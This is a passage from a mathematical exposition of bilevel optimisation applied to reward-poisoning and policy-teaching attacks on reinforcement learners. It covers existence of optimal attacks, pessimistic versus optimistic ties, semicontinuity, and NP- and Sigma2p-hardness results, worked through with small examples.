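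Salas proves a more general existence theorem, in which the follower's set of options K(x) may depend on the leader's choice x, as long as K(x) is non-empty, compact and continuous in x. He regards continuity as the most demanding condition, because a set of options can expand suddenly when a constraint changes direction. Reward attacks meet it automatically, because changing the rewards does not change which policies the learner can choose. Lower semicontinuity establishes only that a solution exists. It does not help compute one, because smooth bilevel problems can have practically any lower semicontinuous value function, as Bolte and colleagues show.

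### Why the pessimistic case can fail

If the leader assumes the worst, φ(x) is the largest value of F(x, y) over the follower's best responses. The same four steps still show that the limit y is one of the best responses at x, but this now makes φ(x) *at least* the limit of φ(xₖ), which is the wrong inequality. Bolte and colleagues find that the pessimistic counterparts of their results have upper instead of lower semicontinuity. At a tie, the follower may have a best response that is very bad for the leader and that the follower would never choose at nearby values of x, in which case the value function jumps up there.

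Stein and Zemkoho (2026), in *A true single-level reformulation for pessimistic bilevel optimization*, call this a main challenge in solving pessimistic problems, and add that it is easy to find problems with an optimistic solution but no pessimistic one. The two-action example is such a problem when the learner is exact. The actions then tie at (0.5, 0.5), where the attack cost is 1/√2 ≈ 0.707, and only an optimistic attacker can stop at the tie, as in the two-room example.

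The pessimistic value function is lower semicontinuous if the set of responses is *inner semicontinuous*, meaning that for every response y at x and every sequence xₖ that converges to x, there are responses yₖ at xₖ that converge to y. (Salas calls this lower semicontinuity of a set-valued map.) *A Single-Loop Gradient Algorithm for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization via Smooth Approximation* (2025) proves this by choosing a response y at x whose value F(x, y) is within η > 0 of the worst. By inner semicontinuity, there are responses yₖ at xₖ that converge to y, and each φ(xₖ) is at least F(xₖ, yₖ). Taking the limit gives φ(x) − η ≤ lim inf φ(xₖ). Since η can be arbitrarily small, φ(x) ≤ lim inf φ(xₖ). *Single-Loop Gradient Algorithms for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization Problems* (2026) uses the same lemma to prepare for its convergence analysis.

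These two kinds of semicontinuity explain the table. There are finitely many deterministic policies, so any convergent sequence of them is eventually constant. Inner semicontinuity then means that a policy in the near-optimal set at R stays in it under every small enough change to R. The strict set has this property because a shortfall below ε stays below ε after a small enough change, but the closed set doesn't, because even the slightest change can push a shortfall of exactly ε above ε.

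The closed set is outer semicontinuous instead. If a policy's shortfall is at most ε for every reward function in a convergent sequence, it is also at most ε at the limit. The strict set lacks this property because shortfalls below ε can converge to ε. To guarantee lower semicontinuity, an attacker that assumes the worst therefore needs the strict set, and one that assumes the best needs the closed set.

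### Pessimistic problems that do have a solution

Salas gives two existence theorems for pessimistic problems. One covers linear problems, and he says it seems to go back to Lucchetti, Mignanego and Pieri in 1987. It requires the follower's objective to be linear in y and independent of the leader's choice, the constraints to be linear in x and y together, and the set of feasible pairs to be compact. The set of best responses is then inner semicontinuous.

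This theorem doesn't apply to reward attacks, because the learner's objective depends on the attacker's choice. The learner's score is linear in the occupancies, but the attacker chooses the rewards that multiply them. Salas warns about this situation and gives an example of a pessimistic problem without a solution, in which the follower minimises −xy, which is linear in y but depends on x.

In his other theorem, the follower may choose any response whose objective value is at most ε worse than the best, and the leader assumes the worst of these for itself. This tolerance restores the missing pessimistic optimum in the same example, where the leader minimises |x| + y. With ε = 0.01, Salas's formula for the near-optimal set gives a worst case of |x| + 0.01/|x| when x ≤ −0.01 and at least 1 otherwise. The minimum is 0.2, at x = −0.1.

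The theorem uses the closed set with the pessimistic reading, a pairing that failed in the two-action example. It works here because the follower's options form a convex set and its objective is strictly convex. (The printed theorem assumes strict convexity of the leader's objective, but the proof uses it for the follower's.) If a response falls short of the follower's optimum by exactly ε, moving it slightly towards the optimum reduces the gap. Every response on the boundary therefore has neighbours that are less than ε from optimal, and these remain near-optimal when the leader's choice changes a little. A deterministic policy has no such neighbours because it must take either action 1 or action 2.

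When the follower has finitely many actions, using the strict set is enough to guarantee that an optimum exists. In *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, Gan, Han and colleagues (2023) study games in which the leader commits to probabilities over its actions and the follower then picks a single action. The follower may pick any action whose expected payoff is more than the best minus δ, and the leader assumes it will pick the one worst for the leader. They prove that an optimal commitment exists for every δ > 0, given "a properly chosen boundary condition", and note that a slightly different definition in earlier work may have no equilibrium. The leader chooses from a compact set of probabilities, so the problem needs no cost term to keep the search bounded.

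Gan and colleagues also show that if, for each follower action, the leader has a commitment that makes that action the unique best response, then the leader's payoff approaches the optimistic one as δ goes to zero. Similarly, the pessimistic cost of the two-action attack is (1 + ε)/√2, which falls to 0.707, the cost of attacking an exact learner, as ε goes to zero.

*Pure or Unstable* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for ties. In almost all games, a leader can get close to its optimistic payoff even if the follower breaks ties against it. But the paper also warns that a leader who moves too close to an unstable optimum is vulnerable to a follower that accepts slightly less than its best payoff. If an attacker leaves a gap of 0.001 between the two actions, the attack cost is about 0.708, barely above the infimum, but a learner that errs by 0.001 can undo the attack. Guarding against errors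 of up to 0.1 adds a further 0.07 to the attack cost, a small increase for an attacker that doesn't fully trust its model of the learner.

### The existence theorem for admissible policies

In Proposition 1, the main existence result for reward attacks, Banihashem and colleagues prove that their pessimistic reward-design problem has an optimal solution R whenever at least one policy is admissible. The problem is to choose R to minimise the largest value of ‖R − R̄‖₂ − λ · ρ(π, R̄) over policies π in the strict near-optimal set N(R), with every policy in that set required to be admissible.

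**The value function is lower semicontinuous.** Write l(R) for the largest value in the objective. Suppose that l jumps up at some R, so that there are reward functions R₁, R₂, … that converge to R, with every l(Rᵢ) below l(R) by more than some fixed δ > 0. Let π be a policy in N(R) that gives the largest value at R. If π were missing from N(Rᵢ) for infinitely many i, then for each of these i some deterministic policy would score at least ε more than π under Rᵢ. There are only finitely many deterministic policies, so the same one would do this for infinitely many i. The score of a fixed policy is continuous in the rewards, so this policy would also score at least ε more than π under R. This contradicts π's membership of the strict set N(R), so π belongs to N(Rᵢ) for all but finitely many i.

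So π belongs to N(Rᵢ) for all large enough i, and l(Rᵢ) is then at least ‖Rᵢ − R̄‖₂ − λ · ρ(π, R̄). Since l(R) = ‖R − R̄‖₂ − λ · ρ(π, R̄), the true score cancels when we subtract, and l(Rᵢ) − l(R) is at least ‖Rᵢ − R̄‖₂ − ‖R − R̄‖₂. This difference between the norms tends to zero, so l(Rᵢ) cannot stay below l(R) by more than δ.

**The constraint set is closed.** Every policy in N(R) is admissible exactly when some admissible policy beats every inadmissible policy by at least ε. For one admissible and one inadmissible policy, the reward functions that satisfy this inequality form a closed set. Requiring the inequality against all inadmissible policies gives an intersection of finitely many closed sets. Allowing any admissible policy to meet this requirement gives a union of finitely many such intersections, which is also closed. With the closed near-optimal set, the admissible policy would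 have to win by more than ε, and the attacker could approach the boundary but not reach it.

**The constraint set is not empty.** Choose an admissible policy π. Give a reward of t to the action that π takes in each state it visits, and 0 to everything else. The score of π is then t. An inadmissible policy π̃ takes a forbidden action in some state s̃ that it visits, and earns nothing there, so its score is at most

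t · (1 − μ(s̃ | π̃)).

So π outperforms π̃ by at least t · μ(s̃ | π̃), where μ(s̃ | π̃) is the occupancy of s̃ under π̃. This margin exceeds ε if t is large enough, and because there are finitely many policies, a single t works for all of them.

The constraint set is unbounded, so it is not compact, but the norm in the objective limits how far the attacker has to search. The attack just constructed has some finite objective value U, and the true scores of the policies are bounded. Any R whose distance from R̄ is greater than U plus λ times the highest true score (or greater than U, if that score is negative) must have a worse objective value. The attacker can ignore all such R. The remaining set is closed and bounded, so an optimal attack exists by the Weierstrass theorem.

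In the two-room example from earlier, suppose that staying is the only action allowed in room 1 and that λ = 0, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1. A reward of 0.1 for staying in room 1 and 0 for everything else satisfies the constraint. This changes one reward by 0.1 and another by 1, so it costs about 1.005. The attacker can therefore restrict its search to reward functions within 1.005 of the true one. The cheapest of these that satisfies the constraint costs about 0.74.

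### Which assumptions the theorem needs

Varying the assumptions one at a time shows how much of the result depends on each. The arguments here are derived from the definitions rather than quoted from the literature.

Admissibility has to be defined through allowed actions in visited states. Banihashem and colleagues say that their formulation can take any set of policies, but their proof that the constraint set is not empty relies on the definition through actions. Suppose that the only admissible policy is "stay in room 1, and if in room 2, stay there". Under any rewards, it ties with "stay in room 1, and if in room 2, leave", so the constraint set is empty. This cannot happen in an ergodic MDP, where any non-empty set of deterministic policies works.

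The restriction to deterministic policies matters more. Suppose the learner in the two-action example takes action 1, the forbidden one, with probability q. When action 2 is better by g, this policy falls short of the best by q · g, so it is near-optimal whenever q is below 0.1/g. Some positive q meets this condition however large the attacker makes g, so no finite change to the rewards can rule out a near-optimal policy that sometimes takes the forbidden action. The same problem arises with the discounted score in every finite MDP that has an inadmissible policy. A learner that follows a best policy with probability 1 − q and an inadmissible one with probability q has the same occupancies as some stochastic policy, and for small enough q that policy is both near-optimal and inadmissible.

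The other parts of the proof still hold for stochastic policies. The best score is a continuous function of the rewards, so a policy in the strict set stays there under small changes to the rewards. This alone makes the value function lower semicontinuous and the constraint set closed, even with infinitely many policies. The step that fails is finding an attack that satisfies the constraint. With finitely many policies, every inadmissible one incurs at least some fixed positive penalty for its forbidden action, but the penalty for a stochastic policy can be arbitrarily small.

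An attacker that faces stochastic policies can set a weaker goal, such as accepting any policy that takes action 1 with probability at most 0.05. It then needs a gap of at least 0.1/0.05 = 2, at a cost of 3/√2 ≈ 2.12, nearly three times the 0.778 for deterministic policies. This minimum exists with either version of the near-optimal set, because every stochastic policy on the boundary has neighbours just inside the boundary.

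An optimal attack can exist even if the attacker's objective doesn't grow with the size of the change. Suppose the attacker ignores that size and minimises only −λ · ρ(π, R̄) for the worst near-optimal policy. Nothing then bounds the search, but the near-optimal set is always one of finitely many sets of deterministic policies. The objective therefore takes finitely many values, and any attack that attains the smallest is optimal.

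Without a cost, however, there may be no optimal attack on a learner that responds smoothly. A learner with a Boltzmann policy takes action 1 with probability 1/(1 + exp(g/τ)), where τ is the weight of its bonus for randomness. This probability falls towards zero as the gap g grows but never reaches it. If the attacker only wants to minimise this probability, a larger gap is always better, so no attack is optimal. Adding a cost proportional to the distance, or capping the distance, restores an optimum.

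Proposition 1 assumes λ ≥ 0, which suits a benevolent designer. An attacker who wants a low true score needs a negative λ, and the proof also works for that. The true score cancels in the first step whatever its sign, and λ does not appear in the second step or in the construction that makes up the third. In the last step, the bound becomes U plus |λ| times the largest absolute true score. So the theorem also covers attacks that aim to do damage, as long as the attacker assumes the worst and the near-optimal set is strict.

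Suppose that every policy in the two-action example is admissible and that the attacker minimises its cost plus |λ| times the true score. Doing nothing leaves a true score of 1, so the objective is |λ|. Forcing action 2 gives an objective of 0.778. The attacker should therefore force action 2 if |λ| is above 0.778 and leave the rewards alone if it is below. With the closed near-optimal set, an attacker that should act would again have no lowest-cost way to do so.

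If the attacker instead has a fixed budget and minimises only the true score, an optimal attack exists with either version of the set, because the score again takes finitely many values. Any budget above 1.1/√2 is enough to bring the true score down to 0 with either version, but a budget of exactly 1.1/√2 is enough only with the strict set.

When the attacker changes transition probabilities, the set of possible attacks is already compact because the MDP is finite. With the discounted score, each fixed policy's score is continuous in these probabilities, so the first two steps of the proof carry over. The third step may fail, because the attacker cannot raise a probability without limit as it can a reward. In the one-state example, every action leads back to the same state under any transition attack, so the attacker cannot make action 2 the best action. An optimal transition attack therefore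 exists exactly when some transition attack meets the constraint.

The average-reward score may not even be a continuous function of the attack. Suppose a learner starts in room 1, where it earns 0 per step, and never changes rooms unless the attacker gives it some probability of moving from room 1 to room 2, where it earns 1 per step. If that probability is positive, however small, the learner eventually reaches room 2 and stays there, so its score is 1, whereas its score is 0 if the probability is zero. Such jumps don't occur in an ergodic MDP, but an attacker that can set transition probabilities to zero may make the MDP non-ergodic, and the argument then no longer applies.

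## Why bilevel problems are hard in general

An optimal attack can exist even if no fast algorithm can find it. Much of the difficulty comes from the lower level, where a small change in the leader's choice can cause a large change in the follower's best response. The leader's objective may therefore change abruptly, even when both levels have simple formulas.

### A response that jumps

*Accelerated Fully First-Order Methods for Bilevel and Minimax Optimization* (2024) gives a short example in which the leader's objective is discontinuous even though both levels are polynomial. The leader minimises x² + y, and the follower picks y between −1 and 1 to minimise −xy. As in the similar example from Salas, the follower's response switches when x passes zero, here from −1 to 1. The leader's objective is therefore x² − 1 for x < 0 and x² + 1 for x > 0, with a jump of 2 at zero.

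The slope of this objective is 2x everywhere except at zero, so it does not indicate the jump there. A method that follows the slope downhill from x = 1 approaches zero from the right, where the objective is close to 1, although it is close to −1 just to the left of zero.

The slope becomes misleading if the leader minimises (x − 1)² + y instead. On the optimistic reading, the best choice is x = 0, where the objective is 0. A descent method that starts to the right of zero settles at x = 1, where the objective is 1. One that starts to the left moves towards zero, but if a step takes it past zero, the objective rises by almost 2 and the method continues to x = 1. Searching for points with zero slope would also miss the optimum, because the slope just to its left is −2.

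*On Finding Small Hyper-Gradients in Bilevel Optimization* (Chen, Xu and Zhang, 2023) shows how the continuity of the optimistic value function depends on the follower's set of best responses, assuming that this set is always non-empty and compact. If the set varies continuously with the leader's choice, the value function is continuous for every continuous upper-level objective. If the set jumps, the value function is discontinuous for some continuous upper-level objective.

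A reinforcement learner's best policy can switch just as abruptly. In an example from *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (2024), an agent at position x earns a reward of cx, where c is a constant. It should go right if c is positive and left if c is negative, so the best policy reverses when c changes sign and otherwise stays the same. Changes to the transitions can have the same effect. In another example, an agent that can outrun a treadmill reaches a room with a reward of 10. If the agent is only just fast enough, a slightly faster treadmill changes its best policy.

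The value of the best policy, by contrast, changes gradually. Xu (2025) proves in *The Policy Cliff* that if no reward changes by more than δ, no optimal action value Q(s, a) changes by more than δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, changing the rewards by 0.01 changes these values by at most 0.1. The set of best actions is only outer semicontinuous, so actions can drop out of it suddenly when a tie is broken. In the two-room example, the learner's best discounted score has a kink but no jump at a payment of 0.9, but the policy switches there, and an attacker who cares about the policy has to deal with that switch.

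In a finite MDP with fixed transitions, linear inequalities in the rewards determine which policy is optimal. These inequalities divide the space of reward functions into flat-sided regions, and the learner's policy switches only at the boundaries between them. The attacker's objective is convex within each region, but there may be as many regions as deterministic policies, and the attacker has to find the right one.

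### Smooth problems with arbitrary value functions

Bilevel problems in general can behave far worse than this. Bolte and colleagues prove that every proper lower semicontinuous function with a closed domain is the value function of some smooth bilevel problem whose follower has only three real variables and no constraints. The domain is the set of points where the function is finite, and "proper" means that this set is not empty and the function is never −∞. "Smooth" means that both objectives can be differentiated any number of times.

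The proof starts from the function f that the value function should equal.

1. Because f is lower semicontinuous, the points (x, t) on or above its graph form a closed set.
2. By a theorem of Whitney, every closed set is the zero set of some smooth function. So there is a smooth function h(x, t) that is zero when t ≥ f(x) and non-zero otherwise.
3. Let the follower choose t to minimise h(x, t)². Its best responses are then all the values t ≥ f(x).
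4. Let the leader's objective be t itself. On the optimistic reading, the follower picks the smallest of its best responses, which is f(x).

This handles the points where f is finite. For the others, Bolte and colleagues use Whitney's theorem again to get a smooth function g(x) that is zero exactly on the domain of f. They give the follower two more variables, u and v, and add (g(x) · u)² + (1 − uv)² to its objective. Inside the domain, the follower can make this sum zero by choosing uv = 1. Outside it, the follower can bring the sum closer to zero by shrinking u and setting v = 1/u, but can never reach zero, so no best response exists and the value is infinite by convention.

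The theorem allows some strange objectives. One is the negative of Thomae's function, which is 0 at every irrational number and −1/q at a fraction p/q in lowest terms, so it is discontinuous at every fraction. Another is the Cantor staircase, which climbs from 0 to 1 although its slope is zero almost everywhere, so a gradient method would have no direction to move in.

Whitney's theorem may produce functions that nobody would write down, so Bolte and colleagues also study polynomials. If both objectives are polynomials and each of the follower's variables lies in a bounded interval, the possible value functions are exactly those that are lower semicontinuous, bounded on every compact set and *semi-algebraic*. A function is semi-algebraic if finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities describe its graph. This excludes Thomae's function but still allows any finite number of jumps. Jumps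 can occur even when the follower's problem is required to be convex, because every lower semicontinuous function made of finitely many polynomial pieces on semi-algebraic regions is still possible.

### One level above NP

These results describe the shape of the leader's objective. Bolte and colleagues also prove a computational result using the *polynomial hierarchy*, a ranking of decision problems by the kind of question to be answered.

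The first level is NP, the class of problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. If the question is whether an attack can bring the attacker's objective below c, the natural proof is an attack together with the learner's response. Checking this proof means confirming that the response is the learner's best, which is a claim about every other response. The full question is therefore whether there is an attack and a response to it such that, for every alternative response, the learner does no better.

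Questions of the form "is there an X such that for every Y some quickly checkable condition holds?" make up the class Σ₂ᵖ, one level above NP. "Σ₂ᵖ-hard" means the same for this class as "NP-hard" does for NP. Nobody has proved that the two levels differ, but complexity theorists generally believe they do. Problems in NP are often solved by translating them into integer programmes. If the levels differ, no fast translation can do this for a Σ₂ᵖ-hard problem.

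Bolte and colleagues show that it is Σ₂ᵖ-hard to decide whether the optimal value of a polynomial bilevel problem is below a given number c. This holds even if the polynomials have degree at most five and the follower's variables lie between 0 and 1. Their proof encodes the subset sum interval problem, which asks whether a given range contains a whole number that is not the sum of any subset of a given list. For the list 1, 2, 5, the answer is yes for the range 2 to 5, because no subset adds up to 4, and no for the range 5 to 8. For a long list, there seems to be no short way to prove that a number is unreachable, since the claim concerns every subset.

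In the encoding, the leader chooses a number S in the range by setting its binary digits. The follower chooses how much of each listed number to include, from none to all of it. The follower minimises the squared difference between its total and S, plus a penalty that is zero only when it includes each number entirely or not at all. This minimum is zero exactly when some subset adds up to S. The leader's objective is the negative of this minimum, so the leader can get below zero only by choosing an S that no subset adds up to. The follower also controls a variable that makes the leader's objective 1 if any of the leader's digits is not 0 or 1.

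Bolte and colleagues point out that this proof covers only the optimistic version and does not extend to the pessimistic one. They also do not establish the same hardness for convex lower-level problems, because their method of making the lower level convex may produce an enormous problem.

### Linear problems are already NP-hard

A linear programme is easy to solve, but a bilevel problem made of two linear programmes is NP-hard. Jeroslow (1985) and Hansen, Jaumard and Savard (1992) are usually credited with this result. Buchheim (2023), in *Bilevel linear optimization belongs to NP and admits polynomial-size KKT-based reformulations*, explains the construction behind it. The leader chooses x between 0 and 1, and the follower chooses the largest y that satisfies y ≤ x and y ≤ 1 − x. The follower's response is therefore the smaller of x and 1 − x, which is zero only if x is 0 or 1. A leader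 that must make y zero therefore faces a yes-or-no choice, even though every formula is linear.

Salas gives a full proof along these lines, following Ben-Ayed and Blair (1990), using a knapsack problem in which each item's value equals its weight. The leader chooses what fraction of each item to pack, and the leader's objective is the total value packed minus a penalty of M times the sum of the follower's responses. Salas shows that if M exceeds the square of the largest weight, packing whole items is always better than packing fractions. For example, if the items weigh 2 and 3 and the limit is 4, half of the lighter item and all of the heavier one fill the knapsack, for a value of 4. With M = 10 the penalty is 5, so the objective is −1. Packing only the heavier item gives 3, which is optimal.

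Linear bilevel problems are hard even when their numbers are small. This proof alone does not show that, because knapsack problems are easy when the weights are small numbers. But the construction with x and 1 − x can express any linear problem with yes-or-no variables, including many that are hard even with small numbers. Buchheim also cites a result of Vicente and colleagues that it is NP-hard to check whether a given solution is even locally optimal.

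The decision version of a linear bilevel problem nevertheless belongs to NP, on both the optimistic and the pessimistic reading. Buchheim proves this and believes that nobody had published a rigorous proof before. In the optimistic case, the short proof of a "yes" answer is a *basis* of the follower's problem, which specifies the variables that may be non-zero and so determines a corner of the follower's feasible set. Once the basis is known, the remaining problem is a linear programme, so Buchheim attributes the NP-hardness entirely to the choice of basis.

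Exact methods replace the follower's problem with its KKT conditions, which require one of two quantities to be zero for each of the follower's constraints. These methods have to choose which one, so m constraints give 2ᵐ combinations. The branch-and-bound method that Salas describes rules out many of these early, but in the worst case it has to check all of them.

### Lower levels that behave better

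The best-known way to avoid jumps is to assume that the follower's objective is *strongly convex*. A function is strongly convex if it curves upwards at least as much as some fixed parabola in every direction. The follower then has exactly one best response. If the objectives are also smooth enough and the follower has no constraints, the response y*(x) changes smoothly with x, and the slope of the leader's objective F(x, y*(x)) is

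∂F/∂x + (dy*/dx) · ∂F/∂y.

Adding 0.05y² to the follower's objective in the jumping example changes the follower's response to 10x for x between −0.1 and 0.1, so it no longer jumps from −1 to 1 at x = 0. The leader's objective becomes continuous, with a minimum of −0.99 at x = −0.1.

Strong convexity at the lower level doesn't make the leader's objective convex. For example, if the leader's objective doesn't depend on the follower's choice, the problem is to minimise an arbitrary smooth function, which can have many local minima. Algorithms for this setting therefore usually look for a *stationary point*, where the slope is zero, without guaranteeing a global optimum.

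Ordinary convexity is too weak even for that. The follower's objective in the jumping example is linear in y and therefore convex. Chen and colleagues add a case in which the leader's objective is simply (x + 1)²/2, but a broad class of gradient-based algorithms never leaves the starting point x = 0. The follower's variables form a long chain, and each gradient evaluation reveals only the next one. The leader's gradient depends only on variables in the second half of the chain, which the algorithm doesn't reach in the time allowed. The example applies only to this class of algorithms, because the follower minimises a quadratic function and solving a system of linear equations would give its response directly.

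Some conditions between convexity and strong convexity are enough. The *Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition* requires the squared length of the follower's gradient to be at least a fixed multiple of the gap between the follower's objective value and its optimum. It allows several best responses, but Chen and colleagues prove that, under further smoothness assumptions, a gradient method can still find approximate stationary points efficiently. *Set Smoothness Unlocks Clarke Hyper-stationarity in Bilevel Optimization* (2025) extends such guarantees to a notion of stationarity for objectives with kinks. *Bilevel Optimization with Lower-Level Uniform Convexity* (2026) studies another intermediate class and notes that strong convexity and the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition are still the common assumptions.

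### Whether a planner's problem has this regularity

An exact planner in a discounted MDP solves a linear programme. Let d(s, a) be the occupancy of a state-action pair and p(s) the probability of starting in state s. The planner maximises

Σ d(s, a) · R(s, a)

over all non-negative d that satisfy, for every state s,

Σₐ d(s, a) = (1 − γ) · p(s) + γ · Σ P(s′, a′, s) · d(s′, a′),

where the last sum runs over all pairs (s′, a′). The objective is linear and has no curvature at all, so it is not strongly convex after a change of sign. The optimum lies at a corner of the feasible set, and a change in the rewards can move it to another corner.

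Linear programmes have a different kind of regularity, in that for fixed rewards the planner's loss grows at least in proportion to its distance from the set of optimal solutions. *Accelerated Fully First-Order Methods for Bilevel and Minimax Optimization* shows that a condition of this type prevents jumps, but only if the same constant of proportionality works for every choice the leader can make. For a planner, the constant shrinks to zero as the rewards approach a tie. In the jumping example, the constant is |x|, which is zero exactly where the response jumps.

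Entropy regularisation, the bonus for random actions described earlier, brings the planner closer to the favourable case. Xu proves that the optimal policy then changes by at most a constant times the change in the rewards. The negated regularised objective is strongly convex when there is only one state. It need not be when there are several, but the optimal policy still varies smoothly with the rewards.

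The strength of this guarantee depends on the weight τ of the bonus. Near a tie between two actions, the probability of taking the better one rises at a rate of 1/(4τ) per unit of difference in their values, which is 2.5 for τ = 0.1 and 25 for τ = 0.01. A small τ replaces the jump with a very steep slope, which is still hard for an algorithm to handle. A large τ makes the slope gentler, but the learner acts more randomly. With τ = 0.1 and a difference of 0.1, the learner takes the worse action about 27% of the time.

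The entropy bonus also changes the attacker's problem. *Accelerated Fully First-Order Methods for Bilevel and Minimax Optimization* gives an example with a convex lower level in which adding a quadratic term, however small, turns the leader's objective from a quadratic function into a linear one with no lower bound. Ties are again the cause. If a planner is indifferent between two actions, an optimistic attacker can count on it to take the one the attacker prefers, but a learner with an entropy bonus of any size takes each action half of the time. Regularisation is therefore a good model of a learner that uses it, but an attacker facing an exact planner has to justify it as an approximation.

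### What general hardness does not prove about attacks on MDPs

A hardness theorem for bilevel problems in general shows only that some of them are hard, and the hard ones may not include attacks on MDPs, which are a special class. Proving that a type of attack is hard requires encoding a known hard problem in an MDP, as Zhang and Parkes did for payments with a limited budget.

The constructions in this section do not apply directly to reward attacks. A finite MDP has finitely many deterministic policies, so an attack on an exact planner cannot produce anything like Thomae's function. In the standard proof for linear bilevel problems, the leader changes the follower's constraints, but a reward attack does not change the set of possible occupancies.

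The Σ₂ᵖ result relies on a follower whose problem is hard. An exact planner's problem is easier, since a linear programme can check in polynomial time whether a given policy is optimal. Consider an optimistic attacker who asks whether some reward change within a budget makes an exact planner adopt a policy that meets a goal checkable in polynomial time. If the budget limits the sum of the absolute changes, the policy is a short proof of a "yes", because a linear programme can find the smallest change that makes it optimal. This question is therefore in NP and cannot be Σ₂ᵖ-hard unless NP = Σ₂ᵖ, though it may still be NP-hard. A corner of the planner's feasible set corresponds to a deterministic policy, so choosing a policy plays the same role as choosing a basis does in Buchheim's proof.

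Worst-case hardness also concerns how computing time grows with the size of the problem, so small problems may still be solvable. An MDP with ten states and two actions has 1,024 deterministic policies, and an attacker could compute the cost of forcing each one. Hardness is also not a defence in itself, because an attacker may be satisfied with an attack that costs somewhat more than the minimum, and these theorems do not rule out a fast way to find one.

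## Accepting any of several policies makes the problem hard

Banihashem and colleagues prove that the admissible-set problem, in which the leader accepts any policy that takes allowed actions in the states it visits, is hard to solve even approximately. Their Theorem 1 covers the special case λ = 0:

minimise ‖R − R̄‖₂ over R, subject to every policy in N(R) being admissible.

This problem is the same for a benevolent designer and for an attacker who would be content with any of several policies.

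Theorem 1 states that, for any constant p between 0 and 1, it is NP-hard to tell instances whose optimal cost is at most ξ from instances whose optimal cost is above

ξ · √((|S| · |A|)^(1−p)).

This holds for every fixed ε > 0 and every fixed γ strictly between 0 and 1. A fast algorithm that always found an attack within this factor of the minimum cost could be used to distinguish the two kinds of instance, so no such algorithm exists unless P = NP, meaning that every problem in NP has a fast algorithm. With 10,000 state-action pairs and p = 0.1, the factor is about 63.

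General hardness results for bilevel problems left open whether a fast algorithm could find an attack whose cost is close to the minimum. Theorem 1 shows that, for admissible sets, no fast algorithm can guarantee this in the worst case. An optimal attack still exists in each of these instances, because Proposition 1 guarantees one whenever some policy is admissible.

### The reduction from exact cover

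The proof starts from an NP-hard puzzle called *exact cover by three-element sets*. Given 3k elements and a list of l three-element subsets, the question is whether some k of the subsets together contain every element. If they do, they contain each element exactly once. For example, suppose the elements are 1 to 6, so that k = 2, and the subsets are {1, 2, 3}, {2, 4, 5}, {1, 5, 6} and {1, 2, 4}. No two of these contain all six elements, so the answer is no. If we add {4, 5, 6} to the list, the answer is yes, because {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6} form an exact cover.

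Banihashem and colleagues turn the puzzle into an MDP in which the learner makes one real choice. From the starting state, the learner moves at random to either an element state or a state called here the check state.

- **Element states.** There is one for each element. The learner can take an allowed action for each subset that contains the element, which leads to that subset's state, or a forbidden action, which leads to a dead end. The forbidden action loses by the required margin ε only if one of these subset states has a reward of at least 1 − 1/(8l).
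- **Subset states.** There is one for each subset, with a single action and a true reward of 0. The attacker can raise this reward.
- **The check state.** The allowed action has a fixed reward. The forbidden action leads to a random subset state, so it becomes more attractive as the attacker raises the subset rewards. It loses by the required margin only if the subset rewards add up to at most k + 1/8.

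The two thresholds follow from the constants in the proof. Suppose for now that the attacker changes only the subset rewards and never makes them negative. If an exact cover exists, the attacker can raise the reward of each of the k subsets in the cover by 1, to 1. This satisfies every element state and the check state, and the change has Euclidean norm √k. If no exact cover exists, any k or fewer subsets leave some element uncovered. The attacker must then raise at least k + 1 subset rewards to the required level, which brings their total to at least k + 3/4, so the check state fails.

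The attacker could also cheat by changing rewards in the element states or the check state. For example, lowering the reward of the forbidden action at the check state by γ/l makes room for one more subset. The construction therefore contains N copies of the element states, the check state and the dead ends, all connected to the same subset states, so that the attacker has to cheat in every copy. According to the proof, the squared changes in each copy add up to at least (1/3) · (γ/(8l))², so the reward changes needed to cheat have an ℓ2 norm of at least √(N/3) · γ/(8l). The subset states are not copied, so the norm for an exact cover is still √k. A large enough N gives the factor in the theorem.

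For the six-element puzzle with four subsets, γ = 0.9 and p = 0.5, the formula in the proof gives N ≈ 14 billion copies. For a fixed p, N grows only polynomially with the size of the puzzle, which is enough to prove NP-hardness. But the exponent increases as p approaches 0, and the construction gives little information about MDPs small enough to solve exactly in practice.

The printed proof also has a gap, because it tacitly assumes that no subset reward becomes negative. In the four-subset puzzle, the attacker can raise {1, 2, 3}, {2, 4, 5} and {1, 5, 6} to 1, which covers every element, and lower {1, 2, 4} to −1. The total is 2, so the check state is satisfied. This attack costs only 2, although no exact cover exists.

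Adding one more kind of state closes the gap. This repair is derived here and is not in the paper. For each subset, it adds a state with N copies in which an allowed action leads to the subset's state and a forbidden action leads to a dead end. The rewards are chosen so that the forbidden action is worse than the allowed one by ε only if the subset's reward is at least −1/(8l). Negative subset rewards can then reduce the total by at most 1/8, which is too little to allow another subset. The rest of the argument works with slightly different constants, so the theorem still holds.

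### Why more freedom makes the problem harder

Enlarging the set of admissible policies never raises the minimum cost, because every attack that worked before still works. But it can make the minimum much harder to find.

With a single target policy, the constraints are linear in the rewards, so the set of successful attacks is convex. If the attacker accepts any policy in an admissible set, an attack succeeds when at least one admissible policy beats every inadmissible policy by ε. The attacks that achieve this for a given admissible policy form a convex set, but the set of all successful attacks is the union of these sets, which is generally not convex.

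An example with one state and three actions shows this. Suppose the first two actions are allowed, the third is forbidden, and ε = 0.1. The rewards (1.1, 0, 1) work because the first action's reward is 0.1 higher than the forbidden action's, and (0, 1.1, 1) work because the second action's is. Their average, (0.55, 0.55, 1), fails because the forbidden action has the highest reward.

When two of three actions are allowed, the attacker can try both. But an MDP with 30 states and two allowed actions in each has about a billion admissible policies. In the reduction, choosing an admissible policy means choosing which subset covers each element. The problem is easy when every policy is admissible, because the attacker does nothing, and when only one is, because the problem is then convex.

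### Choosing one policy first

Banihashem and colleagues therefore replace the problem with a surrogate, in which the attacker or designer chooses an admissible policy π together with the rewards:

minimise ‖R − R̄‖₂ − λ · ρ(π, R̄) over R and admissible π, subject to every policy in N(R) agreeing with π in the states that π visits.

The surrogate is stricter than the original problem. Suppose one state has two allowed actions with a reward of 1 each and a forbidden action with a reward of 0. With λ = 0 and ε = 0.1, the original problem requires no change to the rewards. The surrogate requires one allowed action to beat the other by 0.1, so the rewards must change by at least 0.1/√2 ≈ 0.07 in Euclidean norm.

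Proposition 2 limits the price of this strictness. Any solution of the surrogate satisfies the original constraint, and its objective value in the original problem is at most

(ε/μ_min) · √(|S| · |A|)

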